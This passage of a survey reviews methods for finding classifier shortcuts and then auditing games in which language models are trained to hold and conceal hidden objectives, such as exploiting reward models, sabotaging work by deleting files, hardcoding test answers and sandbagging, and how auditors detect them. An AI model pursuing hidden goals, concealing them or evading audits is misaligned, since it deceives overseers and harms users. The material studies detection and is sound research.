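Domino needs only the classifier's predictions, not its weights. Eyuboglu and colleagues tested it on 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a classifier and a known failing slice. Some of the slices were rare in the training data, some broke a correlation that held in the rest of the data, and some had many wrong labels. Domino found 36% of them, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods. It still missed nearly two-thirds, even though the scoring used whichever of its proposed slices best matched the known one.

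For slices caused by correlations in ordinary photographs, Domino did worse than sorting images by their true label and prediction, probably because a strong shortcut already determines which images fall into each group. If a network relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs, for example, most of the collapsed lungs it misses will be ones without drains. A confusion matrix might therefore be a good place to start when looking for shortcuts.

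Liu and colleagues built their medical audit on Domino, adding radiology reports and scanner records. In their pneumothorax test, they planted a correlation of 0.7 between support devices and healthy lungs. If devices and healthy lungs each appeared in half of the images, 85% of patients with devices would have healthy lungs, compared with 15% of those without. This is the reverse of the familiar pattern with chest drains, but the program's clues, "tube" and "line", would fit either pattern. Someone would have to check whether the classifier was missing pneumothorax in patients with tubes or wrongly diagnosing it.

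The program's success also depended on the type of flaw. Liu and colleagues trained another classifier to detect enlarged hearts, using data in which only 2% of the positive examples were X-rays taken from the side. When the program used scanner records alone, an average of 9.1 of the 10 most typical images in its best slice had this problem, compared with 3.0 for the errors as a whole. But scanner records state the direction of each X-ray, which was the feature the program had to find. When the flaw was a set of wrong labels, only three of the seven combinations of images, reports and records did better than the errors as a whole. In these tests the failing group made up a fifth of the images, and a rarer failure would probably be harder to find.

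### Starting with words

Methods that group images first and describe them afterwards can fail because images with similar embeddings may have no describable property in common. *PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2023) measured how embedding distance relates to shared attributes, using portraits with 40 labelled attributes. Even when two portraits shared at least five attributes, there was a 34% chance that their CLIP embeddings were farther apart than those of two random portraits.

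PRIME uses an existing model to tag each image with the objects, colours and activities in it, then tries combinations of up to four tags. A combination counts as a failure mode if the classifier's accuracy on images with those tags is much lower than its average for the class, and if dropping any tag from the combination gives a group of images with higher accuracy. For a network that recognises 17 kinds of animals, the search took under five minutes and found 132 failure modes.

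One of them concerned apes. The classifier's overall accuracy for apes was 86%, but it did much worse on new photographs of black apes hanging from branches:

| Tags in the photograph | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Black | 73.2% |
| Hanging | 70.1% |
| Branch | 69.2% |
| Hanging and branch | 56.3% |
| Hanging and black | 56.3% |
| Branch and black | 54.7% |
| All three | 41.2% |

A search over single words would have missed how severe this failure is, but trying many combinations also produces false alarms. With 100 tags, there are about 4.1 million combinations of up to four. If each combination had 30 photographs and a true accuracy of 82%, about 1 in 15,000 would still fall 30 points below average by chance, or roughly 270 false alarms for a single class. Most combinations are too rare to have 30 photographs, so the real number should be much lower, but the results still need to be tested on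 new images. Rezaei and colleagues did this, and for failure modes with three tags the average drop on new images was still 27 points.

PRIME depends on the tagging model, which may lack the relevant terms for a specialised field such as radiology. Its tags can also be ambiguous. If a photograph of a fox is tagged "white", the tag may describe the fox or something behind it.

All of these methods need labelled images to identify the errors. In *What could go wrong?*, Csurka, Hayes and colleagues show that a program can instead separate images by the classifier's confidence, then look for sentences that fit the uncertain images better than similar images with confident predictions. This allows the use of unlabelled images, but a shortcut often makes a classifier confidently wrong, and such errors would be grouped with the confident predictions. On ImageNet, where the researchers analysed each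 class separately, none of their methods recovered more than 22% of the sentences that truly described a failure.

More recent work has extended the search to other kinds of models. *CB-SLICE* (2026) presents a method for classifiers that first predict named concepts, such as the parts of a bird, and reports better results than earlier methods on datasets with known failures. *GH-ESD* (2025) covers models that locate or outline objects. It also criticises the usual benchmarks for focusing on simplified correlations such as the one in Waterbirds. A good score on those benchmarks may be weak evidence that a method can find more complicated failures.

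### Generating new test images

A collection of real images can reveal only failures that occur in it, so Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, generated their test images. They repeatedly prompted the text-to-image model Imagen with "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)" and ran a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet on the results. They used another model, Flamingo, to caption the misclassified images, then generated new images from each caption and measured whether the classifier failed more often. Finally, a program tested individual sentences from the captions with the highest failure rates to find which sentence raised the rate.

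The search needs no image collection and only black-box access to the classifier. People wrote three example captions for Flamingo to imitate. In the main experiment, they also chose three classes and, for each class, one wrong answer to investigate. The table shows how often the classifier gave each wrong answer.

| Class and wrong answer | Sentence found by the search | Rate without it | Rate with it |
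|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat, called a snow leopard | "the background is green" | 0.00022% | 0.0032% |
| Fly, called a bee | "it is on a flower" | 0.0014% | 0.72% |
| Crayfish, called a chain-link fence | "it is in a net" | 0.00047% | 1.73% |

The 3,721-fold increase for crayfish is less serious than it sounds because the starting rate was so low. Even when the crayfish was in a net, the classifier labeled only about 1 image in 58 as a fence. Measuring such rare errors requires a huge number of images. Wiles and colleagues generated 9.1 million images of cats for the first figure in the table, and the classifier labeled 20 of them as snow leopards.

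They also tested 30 real photographs from Google Image Search for each query. The classifier mistook none of the ordinary flies for bees, but it mistook two of the flies on flowers for bees. The number of crayfish it classified as fences rose from zero to four. These samples are small, but both changes are in the predicted direction. Images from two other generators gave similar results.

### Errors that come from the generator

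Failure rates on generated pictures are a poor guide to failure rates on photographs. The same classifier misclassified 16% of cats, 8% of flies and 18% of crayfish in ImageNet's test images, but only 0.11%, 0.48% and 0.93% in plain generated pictures. Wiles and colleagues suspect that the generator tends to produce typical, uncluttered pictures, which are easier to classify.

The generator can also draw some things far too often. About 9% of the generated crayfish were blue, compared with about 1 in 10,000 real ones. And it can underrepresent situations that matter more than the ones the search finds. When the researchers prompted it for Persian cats walking in snow, the classifier labeled them "snow leopard" five times as often as with a green background, and its total error rate was 8.15%. The automatic search missed this because the generator rarely put cats in snow.

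Sometimes the picture does not contain the requested object, as when a prompt for a saltshaker with a slice of lemon produced only the lemon. The generator draws the wrong object an estimated 1.45% of the time for unambiguous prompts. The classifier's total error rate on plain pictures of flies was a third of that, so when failures are this rare, people need to look at the pictures to confirm that the classifier made the error.

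Comparing several classifiers does not reliably show whether the classifier or the generated picture is at fault either. Wiles and colleagues collected 12,332 generated pictures that one ResNet-50 got wrong, and a second ResNet-50 with different starting weights failed on 78% of them. Some of this overlap probably reflects a weakness that the networks share. But if a picture meant to show a saltshaker shows only a lemon, every good classifier will appear to fail on it.

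*Identifying and Mitigating Model Failures through Few-shot CLIP-aided Diffusion Generation* (Chegini and Feizi, 2023) uses generated images to repair a classifier rather than to find its errors. ChatGPT first lists unusual backgrounds for each class, such as deserts and caves for sea lions. CLIP then matches each misclassified real image to one of these backgrounds, and Stable Diffusion generates extra training images of the class against the most frequently matched ones. The repair improved accuracy on difficult images by about 21% across 40 models. The diagnosis is less reliable, because CLIP has to pick a background from the list even if the error had a different cause. The user also has to decide in advance to look for backgrounds instead of, say, colours. The self-correcting agent tested on classifiers with known flaws also generates its own images, but it avoids this restriction by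 choosing its hypotheses as it goes.

### Sparse features

The other place to search is inside the network. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, as with the detector for baseballs and sharks' mouths. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It converts the activations $x$ of one layer into a longer list $z$, in which almost all the numbers are zero, and then reconstructs the activations from that list:

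$$z=\phi(W_{\text{enc}}\,x),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z$$

The function $\phi$ sets small values to zero, and training penalises both poor reconstruction and too many non-zero values in $z$. Each position in $z$ is a sparse feature. Training the autoencoder requires a large collection of inputs, and to name a feature, people have to look at the inputs in that collection that activate it most.

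Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced SHIFT, an early use of sparse features to remove a shortcut, in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained a classifier to identify people's professions from short biographies in which profession and gender always went together. A program then listed the sparse features that most affected the classifier's answers. A person marked the ones that seemed irrelevant to the profession, and switching these off made the classifier rely much less on gender. SHIFT doesn't need biographies that break the link between profession and gender, which helps when none are available, but someone must judge every listed feature.

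Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that detectors of harmful requests generalised less well to unfamiliar data when they used sparse features than when they used the activations directly. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the features also depend on the data used to train the autoencoder. In one case, a feature for refusing requests, found with chat data, did not carry over to ordinary web text.

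This matters for shortcuts because a feature's name may be wrong in a way that can't be detected from the available data. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training examples mention male doctors but no other doctors or men. A neuron active on all these examples could represent doctors or men. If it represents doctors, the model may be choosing a word's gender by profession, but if it represents men, there may be no bias. The only way to tell is to test the neuron on sentences that break the pattern.

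### Reading connections from the weights

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, look for shortcuts in the connections between sparse features. They studied vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches. Each layer of such a network has an attention part, which passes information between patches, and another part, called an MLP, which processes each patch separately. A cross-layer transcoder imitates the MLPs. It converts the input of each MLP into sparse features $z$, and predicts the output of the MLP in layer $l$ from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

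$$\hat y^{\,l}=\sum_{l'=1}^{l}W_{\text{dec}}^{\,l'\to l}\,z^{\,l'}$$

After training, the weights show how strongly one feature can affect another, without running any images through the network. The connection from feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

$$w_{s\to t}=\Big\langle \sum_{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{\,s,l},\;W_{\text{enc}}^{\,t}\Big\rangle,$$

where the sum covers the layers between them. Suppose that $s$ adds (1, 0) to the network's internal signal in one layer and (1, 1) in the next, and that the encoder weights of $t$ are (0.6, 0.3). The sum is (2, 1), so the connection is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.3 = 1.5.

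Many features share the same internal signal, so two features can have a large connection even if they are hardly ever active together. Chen and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each connection by the share of inputs on which both features are active. A connection of 1.5 becomes 0.03 if that share is 2%, and a connection of 4 becomes 0.004 if it is 0.1%. This correction needs data, so the final connections do not come from the weights alone.

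To test whether the connections matter, the researchers took 50 ImageNet classes and replaced the ten most strongly connected features for each class with their average values. They did this in CLIP, DINO (which learned from images without labels), and a transformer trained on ImageNet's labels. The table shows each network's accuracy.

| Features replaced | CLIP | DINO | Trained on ImageNet labels |
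|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Ten random features | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Top ten by weights alone | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Top ten by joint activity alone | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Top ten by the corrected connections | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The fall from 0.60 to 0.22 in CLIP is convincing evidence that the corrected connections identify important features. The effect in DINO is much smaller. Oddly, replacing random features raised CLIP's accuracy by 6 points, which suggests that differences of this size are weak evidence. The test shows that the features matter, but not whether they are real signs of a class or shortcuts.

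### Does the search avoid domain knowledge?

Chen and colleagues describe their work as the first aimed at finding spurious correlations without domain knowledge. For each class, a program picks the feature with the greatest influence on the class logit. It then looks for other features that are strongly connected to this one but rarely active with it in photographs of the class. The program found graffiti for "freight car" and a bird feeder for "hummingbird".

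Both are real shortcuts, but Neuhaus and colleagues had already found them by looking at images. These examples show that the method can recover known shortcuts. The paper doesn't report how many other features the program flagged or how many of those were false alarms. False alarms seem likely because strong connections between features that are rarely active together are also what the correction for joint activity is meant to remove.

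A more serious problem is that the method calls a feature "causal" if it is strongly connected to the class and often active with it. A bird feeder appears in only about 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird photographs, so the method labels it spurious. But water appears in most photographs of ducks, and a hospital's tag might appear on every X-ray of one class. The method would label both causal, although such shortcuts do the most damage when the background or the hospital changes. Telling them apart from genuine features requires the domain knowledge that the method is supposed to make unnecessary.

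The method also uses a lot of data. Chen and colleagues trained each transcoder on 250 million patches and summary tokens from ImageNet's training set. The network trained on ImageNet's labels turns each image into 197 of these, so its transcoder was trained on about 1.27 million images, roughly one pass through the classifier's own training data. They measured joint activity within each class on photographs from ImageNet and two other collections. They acknowledge that people have to interpret the features, that the transcoder captures attention only indirectly, and that its graphs do not fully capture cause and effect.

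In a separate experiment, they used the features to reduce a CLIP-based classifier's reliance on backgrounds in Waterbirds. They identified features used for images with water or land backgrounds, but not both, and replaced them with their average values. Accuracy rose from 48% to 71% for waterbirds on land and fell from 98% to 95% for landbirds on land. This is a good result without retraining the classifier, but the researchers already knew that the background was the problem and needed images sorted by background to fix it.

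### Finding cues in text and testing them on the model

UNMASK, from Ravuru and Srivastava, starts with the training data and examines the model afterwards. A language model proposes patterns, and a program keeps only those that are significantly associated with a label in one part of the sampled examples and again in the rest, which removes many coincidences.

A screening step then looks for signs that the classifier uses the pattern. Suppose the word "never" often accompanies the label "contradiction". The program takes sentence pairs that contain "never" but are not contradictions, and checks whether the classifier wrongly calls them contradictions more often than pairs without the word. If so, the pattern goes on to the removal test, for which the language model GPT-4o rewrites some of the texts to remove the pattern. A program confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model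 checks that the meaning is the same. In a manual check of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 still had the correct label.

Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as a shortcut if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than about 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant. On the sentence-pair task, BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns that reached this stage, and RoBERTa on six. On film reviews, the patterns were mostly words that express approval or disapproval, and BERT relied on none of the 13 that were common enough to test.

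The researchers are only partly right to treat the result on film reviews as a success because such words are legitimate evidence. The test measures whether a classifier depends on a pattern, so a classifier that depended heavily on the word "excellent" would fail too. Whether a pattern is irrelevant is decided earlier, when the language model generates patterns that are "not logically necessary" for the task, and a person should check that decision.

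The most useful result comes from a dataset of online comments labelled toxic or harmless. The ten strongest single words were all insults, which are reasonable evidence of toxicity. UNMASK's ten patterns included words for six of the eight demographic groups that the dataset's creators had labelled, although the program did not have those labels. It missed "male" and "female". Retraining BERT's final layer on examples balanced by nine of these patterns raised its accuracy on the worst group from 59.0% to 71.8%. Earlier researchers had reached 70.1% with groups labelled by hand.

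UNMASK can find only patterns that a short program can detect, so it would miss a shortcut based on tone or topic. When a text contains several patterns, UNMASK normally removes them all at once, which can exaggerate the effect of each.

### What people still have to judge

| Search | Data it uses | Judgement left to people |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, Eyuboglu and colleagues | Labelled held-out images and candidate captions | Whether the description fits, and whether the whole group fails |
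| Liu and colleagues | Labelled test images, with reports or scanner records | What a word such as "portable" means clinically |
| Rezaei and colleagues | Labelled images and a tagging model | Which object a tag refers to, and whether it causes the errors |
| Wiles and colleagues | Generated images | Whether the picture is correct, and whether the situation occurs in practice |
| Chen and colleagues | ImageNet and two other image collections | What a feature represents, and whether it is legitimate |
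| Ravuru and Srivastava | Labelled training text | Whether a confirmed pattern is irrelevant to the task |

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, measured how well people make the first of these judgements. They trained a network to detect objects in everyday photographs, without planting any flaws, and grouped its errors with Domino and another program, PlaneSpot. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups, some of which were random errors, and described where they thought the network did badly. The researchers then collected more photographs that fitted each description. They called a description correct if the network's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its average for the object.

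Among the 136 descriptions for which they found enough photographs, the proportion correct was 73% with Domino, 49% with PlaneSpot and 35% with random errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. A good program can therefore help a great deal, but even with Domino, more than a quarter of the descriptions were wrong.

People could not judge whether a description was correct by how well it matched the images. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 images displayed were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions based on the two programs. A description can match the images well and still be wrong because the programs select errors. Suppose a network detects 80% of giraffes overall and 80% of giraffes behind fences. If a program picks out the 20 misses from 100 photographs of giraffes behind fences, "behind a fence" will describe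 all 20, even though fences don't make the network more likely to miss a giraffe.

The students also disagreed with each other. Three students saw each group, and their descriptions were all equivalent for only a quarter of the groups that the two programs produced. For 30% of the groups, all three descriptions were different. Several students said they wanted to see more images, and one wanted to look up others that matched the description to see how good it was. Johnson and colleagues recommend building this into the tools. They also suggest that a program deliberately retrieve images that contradict a description, since people tend to look for ones that support it.

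## Blind audits of language models with a hidden behaviour

Researchers use auditing games to measure how well auditors can find an unknown flaw in a language model. They can count a classifier's errors on labelled examples because it chooses from a fixed list of answers, but a language model can write almost anything, and nobody has a list of everything it might do wrong. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and auditors try to identify it. The organisers decide whether the auditors may use the training data, the model's activations, or only conversation with the model. They can then compare success rates with and without the training data to measure how much it helps.

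Human auditors can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the hidden behaviour. There are also too few experts for reliable statistics. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) therefore uses language-model agents instead. Many agents can start from the same state, each with different tools.

An agent might also find the planted flaw by looking inside its tools instead of testing the model. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes precautions against this. The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, can only send code to a calculator that returns a clinical model's predictions. Because the flaw sits inside the calculator, the researchers made sure that flawed and clean models return predictions in the same form. They also saved every call and read those in which the code tried to look inside the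 calculator.

### A model that exploits its own grader

The most widely reused game comes from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that scores answers so that training can make high-scoring ones more likely. The hidden objective in this game was to do whatever reward models score highly, even when it doesn't help the user.

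*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 acquired this objective. Its pretraining text included synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper that listed 52 preferences all reward models supposedly share. These ranged from harmless ones, such as including chocolate in recipes, to harmful ones, such as avoiding telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why. To win, an auditor has to find what connects the odd behaviours, not just list them.

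*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that success at this task in earlier work "crucially relied on training data access", which implies that no team found the objective from the model alone.

Teams also identified the objective by inspecting sparse features, as Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Model Organism Lottery*. But Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the interpretability tools in these earlier experiments worked by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour back to the training data.

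The AI agents of 2025 similarly depended on the data. A single agent solved the game 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to winning. These rates may be too high, because the researchers also used this game while developing the agents.

The agents could win using sparse features from an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but not when the autoencoder's training text lacked the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the first autoencoder worked partly as a complicated way of searching the incriminating text. An auditor who uses such features therefore still benefits from the dataset, even without opening it.

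### The same game without the data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then built a tool that does not need the documents. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The first, the verbaliser (AV), receives an activation $h$ from the audited model and writes a description $z$. The second, the reconstructor (AR), receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training makes the error as small as possible:

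$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert h-\text{AR}(z)\big\rVert^2,\qquad z\sim \text{AV}(h)$$

If always guessing the average activation gives an error of 1.0 and the reconstructor's error is 0.3, the descriptions account for 70% of the variation. The autoencoders in the study reached 60% to 80%. This objective does not require descriptions to be true, and some mention details that do not appear in the text. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring words and check them by other means.

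They trained the autoencoder on general text that did not include the invented documents, but both of its parts started as copies of the audited model, so they already contained whatever that model had learned from those documents. The method therefore needs the model's weights and a large general corpus, but not the original training data. It also takes a lot of computing power. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

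Anthropic reports that agents with this tool and no training data found the hidden objective in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% for agents with other tools. In a typical successful attempt, the agent asked the model for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and read descriptions of the model's activations that mentioned known biases of reward models. This is the clearest evidence from the game that an auditor can find the objective without the training data, although most attempts failed.

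The researchers also had help that an ordinary auditor would lack. They read activations from just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through described individual biases but did not mention reward models. An auditor who did not already know the answer might easily have chosen that layer.

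Agents that could search only the pretraining text often searched for "reward model" and found the invented paper almost immediately, and the new tool did not help them further. Agents with all the training data did worse. They seemed to assume that the problem came from the later stages of training and mostly searched there. The new tool did improve these agents' success rate.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that pre-release model audits now commonly use these tools, and adds training to reduce unsupported claims.

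### AuditBench

One model with one objective cannot show how well a tool works in general. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 behaviours such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation, and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They produced four versions of each behaviour by combining two ways of implanting it with two ways of concealing it:

- To implant a behaviour, they trained the model either on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, or on 40,000 documents describing it.
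- To conceal it, they trained the model on evasive answers to probing questions. The stronger version, KTO, also penalised the model's earlier admissions.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always talk to the model, and in most conditions it had one more tool. None of the tools searched the training data. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tools.

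Three of the tools changed the format of the conversation. In text completion, the model continued ordinary text outside a chat; in user sampling, it wrote the user's next message; and in prefilling, the agent supplied the first words of the model's answer. Each tool also had an assisted version, in which a helper model wrote many different prompts and ran them all.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
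|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, unassisted | 34.5–35.0% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need only black-box access, if the model's owner allows their unusual formats. They seem to work partly by getting the model to reproduce its training data. Assisted text completion succeeded on 86.6% of attempts with document-trained models under the weaker concealment training, and on 82.6% under the stronger. One hidden behaviour was giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. With user sampling, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked there. The agent then tested how the model treated people from different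 companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts for the document-trained version and 14 of 16 for the conversation-trained one.

Tools that read or alter activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the weaker concealment. On conversation-trained models with the same concealment, success stayed at about 34%. With the stronger concealment, these tools lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points for both kinds of model. Across all tools, success averaged 51.3% on the easiest of the four groups and 22.2% on the hardest, the conversation-trained models with stronger concealment. Testing a tool only on the easiest group would therefore greatly overstate how well it works.

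The agent often missed the right answer even when a tool gave it useful output. For one model, sparse features pointed to the input and output formats of programming competitions. The model's hidden behaviour was to write code that contained the expected test answers instead of solving the problem, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed it. In two-thirds of the runs that offered unassisted text completion, the agent never used it. Steering models towards honesty led them to report faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on those.

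These figures do not include false alarms, because every model had a planted behaviour. Conversation alone may also fail to reveal an ability that a model conceals. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a game from 2025 in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately performed badly on tests.

### An audit that included clean models

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting files or giving unhelpful answers, and audited them alongside two clean models. Petri generated about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who did not know which models were which studied the results and identified all five correctly within two hours. The researcher put the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each clean model.

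The automated audit alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had flagged individual conversations that showed sabotage by the other two, but the averages and the overall summary did not reveal it. The clean models also behaved somewhat erratically, which made the saboteurs' averages look normal. The human auditor found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations, which took far less reading than the training data would have required. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so the audit does not show whether the same procedure would catch a saboteur trained to hide it.

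### Subtracting the original model

Many language models are fine-tuned versions of an existing one, which means that someone has trained them further on a smaller dataset. An auditor who has both versions can compare their activations on the same text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used 10,000 pieces of general text and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens:

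$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(h^{\text{ft}}_{j}(x_i)-h^{\text{base}}_{j}(x_i)\Big)$$

Here $h^{\text{ft}}_j$ and $h^{\text{base}}_j$ are the activations of the fine-tuned and original models at token $j$, taken from the middle layer, and $N$ is the number of texts. Suppose an activation has only two numbers. On one text, fine-tuning changes it from (1.0, 0.2) to (1.1, 0.8), and on another from (−0.5, 0.4) to (−0.6, 1.0). The differences are (0.1, 0.6) and (−0.1, 0.6), which average to (0, 0.6). The changes specific to each text cancel, leaving a shift that is present whatever the text is about.

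To interpret this shift, the researchers found the words most closely associated with it. They also added a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered unrelated questions. For a model trained to express a love of cats, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". With the shift added, a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist produced text about cat coffee.

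They then gave this information to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to identify the training topic of each of 33 fine-tuned models. A grader scored each answer from 1 to 5.

| Agent's information | Queries allowed | Found the broad topic (score of 2 or more) | Gave specific details (4 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
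| Conversation only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A score of 2 is easy to reach. For a model trained on false facts about baking, it requires only naming baking as the topic, without identifying any of the false facts. Still, the agent identified the cat-loving model from the subliminal-learning experiments without asking it any questions.

Auditors can also train the original model to imitate the audited model's answers. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) collected answers to ordinary chat prompts from AuditBench's 14 document-trained models with the weaker concealment, then trained copies of the original Llama model on those answers. The copies acquired knowledge of the hidden behaviour more readily than the tendency to conceal it. A blind auditor given three answers to questions that pressed for disclosure identified at least the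 topic in 78% of trials for the copies, compared with 38% for the models they imitated.

Removing answers that visibly displayed the behaviour made no significant difference, so the copies seem to have learned it subliminally. The gain was much smaller when the copy started from a different base model or when the audited model had received the stronger concealment training. Copies of a model with no planted behaviour produced false alarms in at most 1.5% of answers for 12 of the 14 behaviours, but the rate reached 16.5% for the other two, self-promotion and encouraging emotional attachment.

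### Are planted behaviours unusually easy to read?

Minder and colleagues warn that their results may overstate how well activation differences work. All the examples in a narrow fine-tuning dataset share a subject, so a model can reduce its training error by favouring that subject whatever the input. To test this explanation, they took the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the shift caused by fine-tuning and replaced it with the original model's values. Errors on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models tested, while errors on general text fell in two of them. This suggests that the shift is largely a form of overfitting.

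Fine-tuning on a broad range of conversations, as developers do to turn a language model into a chatbot, left little or no readable trace. Mixing an equal amount of unrelated text into the training data made the agents fail on the false-fact models, although it also weakened the false beliefs in some of those models.

Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods to implant three behaviours in models with about one billion parameters: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military discussions. To control for the strength of the behaviour, they adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour displayed it about equally often. They then gave the models' activations to activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, and had an investigator infer the behaviour from the replies.

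The investigator was right 41.1% of the time on average for the directly trained models, but only 10.8% of the time when the researchers had built the behaviour into an ordinary stage of training instead of adding it afterwards. The rate was 16.3% for models that had learned the behaviour by imitating another model's answers. Unlike Prasanna and colleagues' main copies, these models started from a different base model. The test also used their activations rather than their answers to questions about the behaviour.

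In Szablewski and colleagues' study, mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide the behaviour. It clearly reduced the investigator's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, increased it in two and made little difference in four. These results may differ from Minder and colleagues' because Szablewski and colleagues kept the behaviour equally strong when they added the unrelated data. In both studies the training method strongly affected the result, so a high score on one kind of planted model is weak evidence that the investigator will succeed on a model whose flaw arose in another way. The best results in the second study also generally required the original model for comparison, and many leading models have no suitable one available.

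In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested similar tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. An agent looked for unexpected answers to mostly real user prompts, edited the prompts, and measured how often the behaviour persisted. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. After the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

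The researchers then asked another language model to predict which edits would change a behaviour. They gave it either the conversation alone or the conversation plus one of three tools: sparse features, activation oracles or a natural language autoencoder. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two models in the main test, although all three had helped in games with planted behaviours.

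A planted behaviour often shows up as a concept that does not belong in the conversation, such as a secret word that nobody has mentioned. In the natural cases, the cause was usually visible in the prompt, and the tools tended to describe the cause and the behaviour without connecting them. The causal link was explicit in the autoencoder's descriptions for only 0.6% of the edits that changed a behaviour.

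The test did not allow the predictor to edit the prompt, because that would have revealed the answer. An auditor can edit prompts, and a full investigation done this way cost about one or two dollars. It required a prompt on which the behaviour appeared, but not the training data or the weights.

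## Unintended behaviour found in released language models

Language models often acquire behaviours that nobody deliberately trained into them. After a model has learned from a large body of general text, its developers train it further on many smaller datasets, a stage called post-training. One dataset may teach it to write code and another to refuse dangerous requests, and each can contain accidental patterns. If most of the formally worded requests are in the coding dataset, for example, the model may start to answer formal language with code.

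In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe many failures of this kind, which they attribute to separate "chunks" of training data. When they asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 5+8=13?", the model denied it, then gave 5+8=13 as the right answer. It could evidently do the sum, so something about the question seems to have triggered a tendency to correct people. When a parent wrote that they had accidentally locked their son in a room, the larger Claude Opus 4.5 treated the message as an amusing riddle.

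It is hard to say exactly what makes Haiku reject correct sums. Murray and colleagues asked it about 2+5=7 in dozens of ways, 20 times each. Haiku said no every time to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?". It also rejected most other small sums, except some in which the two numbers were equal or the first was twice the second. People would be unlikely to guess this pattern in advance, so the researchers built a program to search for such failures.

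### How SURF searches for misplaced behaviour

The program, SURF, needs only black-box access to the model. Someone first has to write a rubric that describes the unwanted behaviour, such as telling users they are wrong when they are right. SURF also needs a list of prompt attributes, which are short descriptions such as "The query is in Russian". The search then repeats five steps:

1. Draw up to five attributes at random.
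2. Have a language model write a prompt that fits all of them. Each round produces about 360 prompts.
3. Send each prompt to the model under test, and have another language model score the answer from 0 to 100 by how badly it violates the rubric. A score above 70 means a clear failure.
4. Keep the highest-scoring prompts from all rounds so far.
5. Give each attribute a weight based on the prompts that were kept, and use these weights for the next draw.

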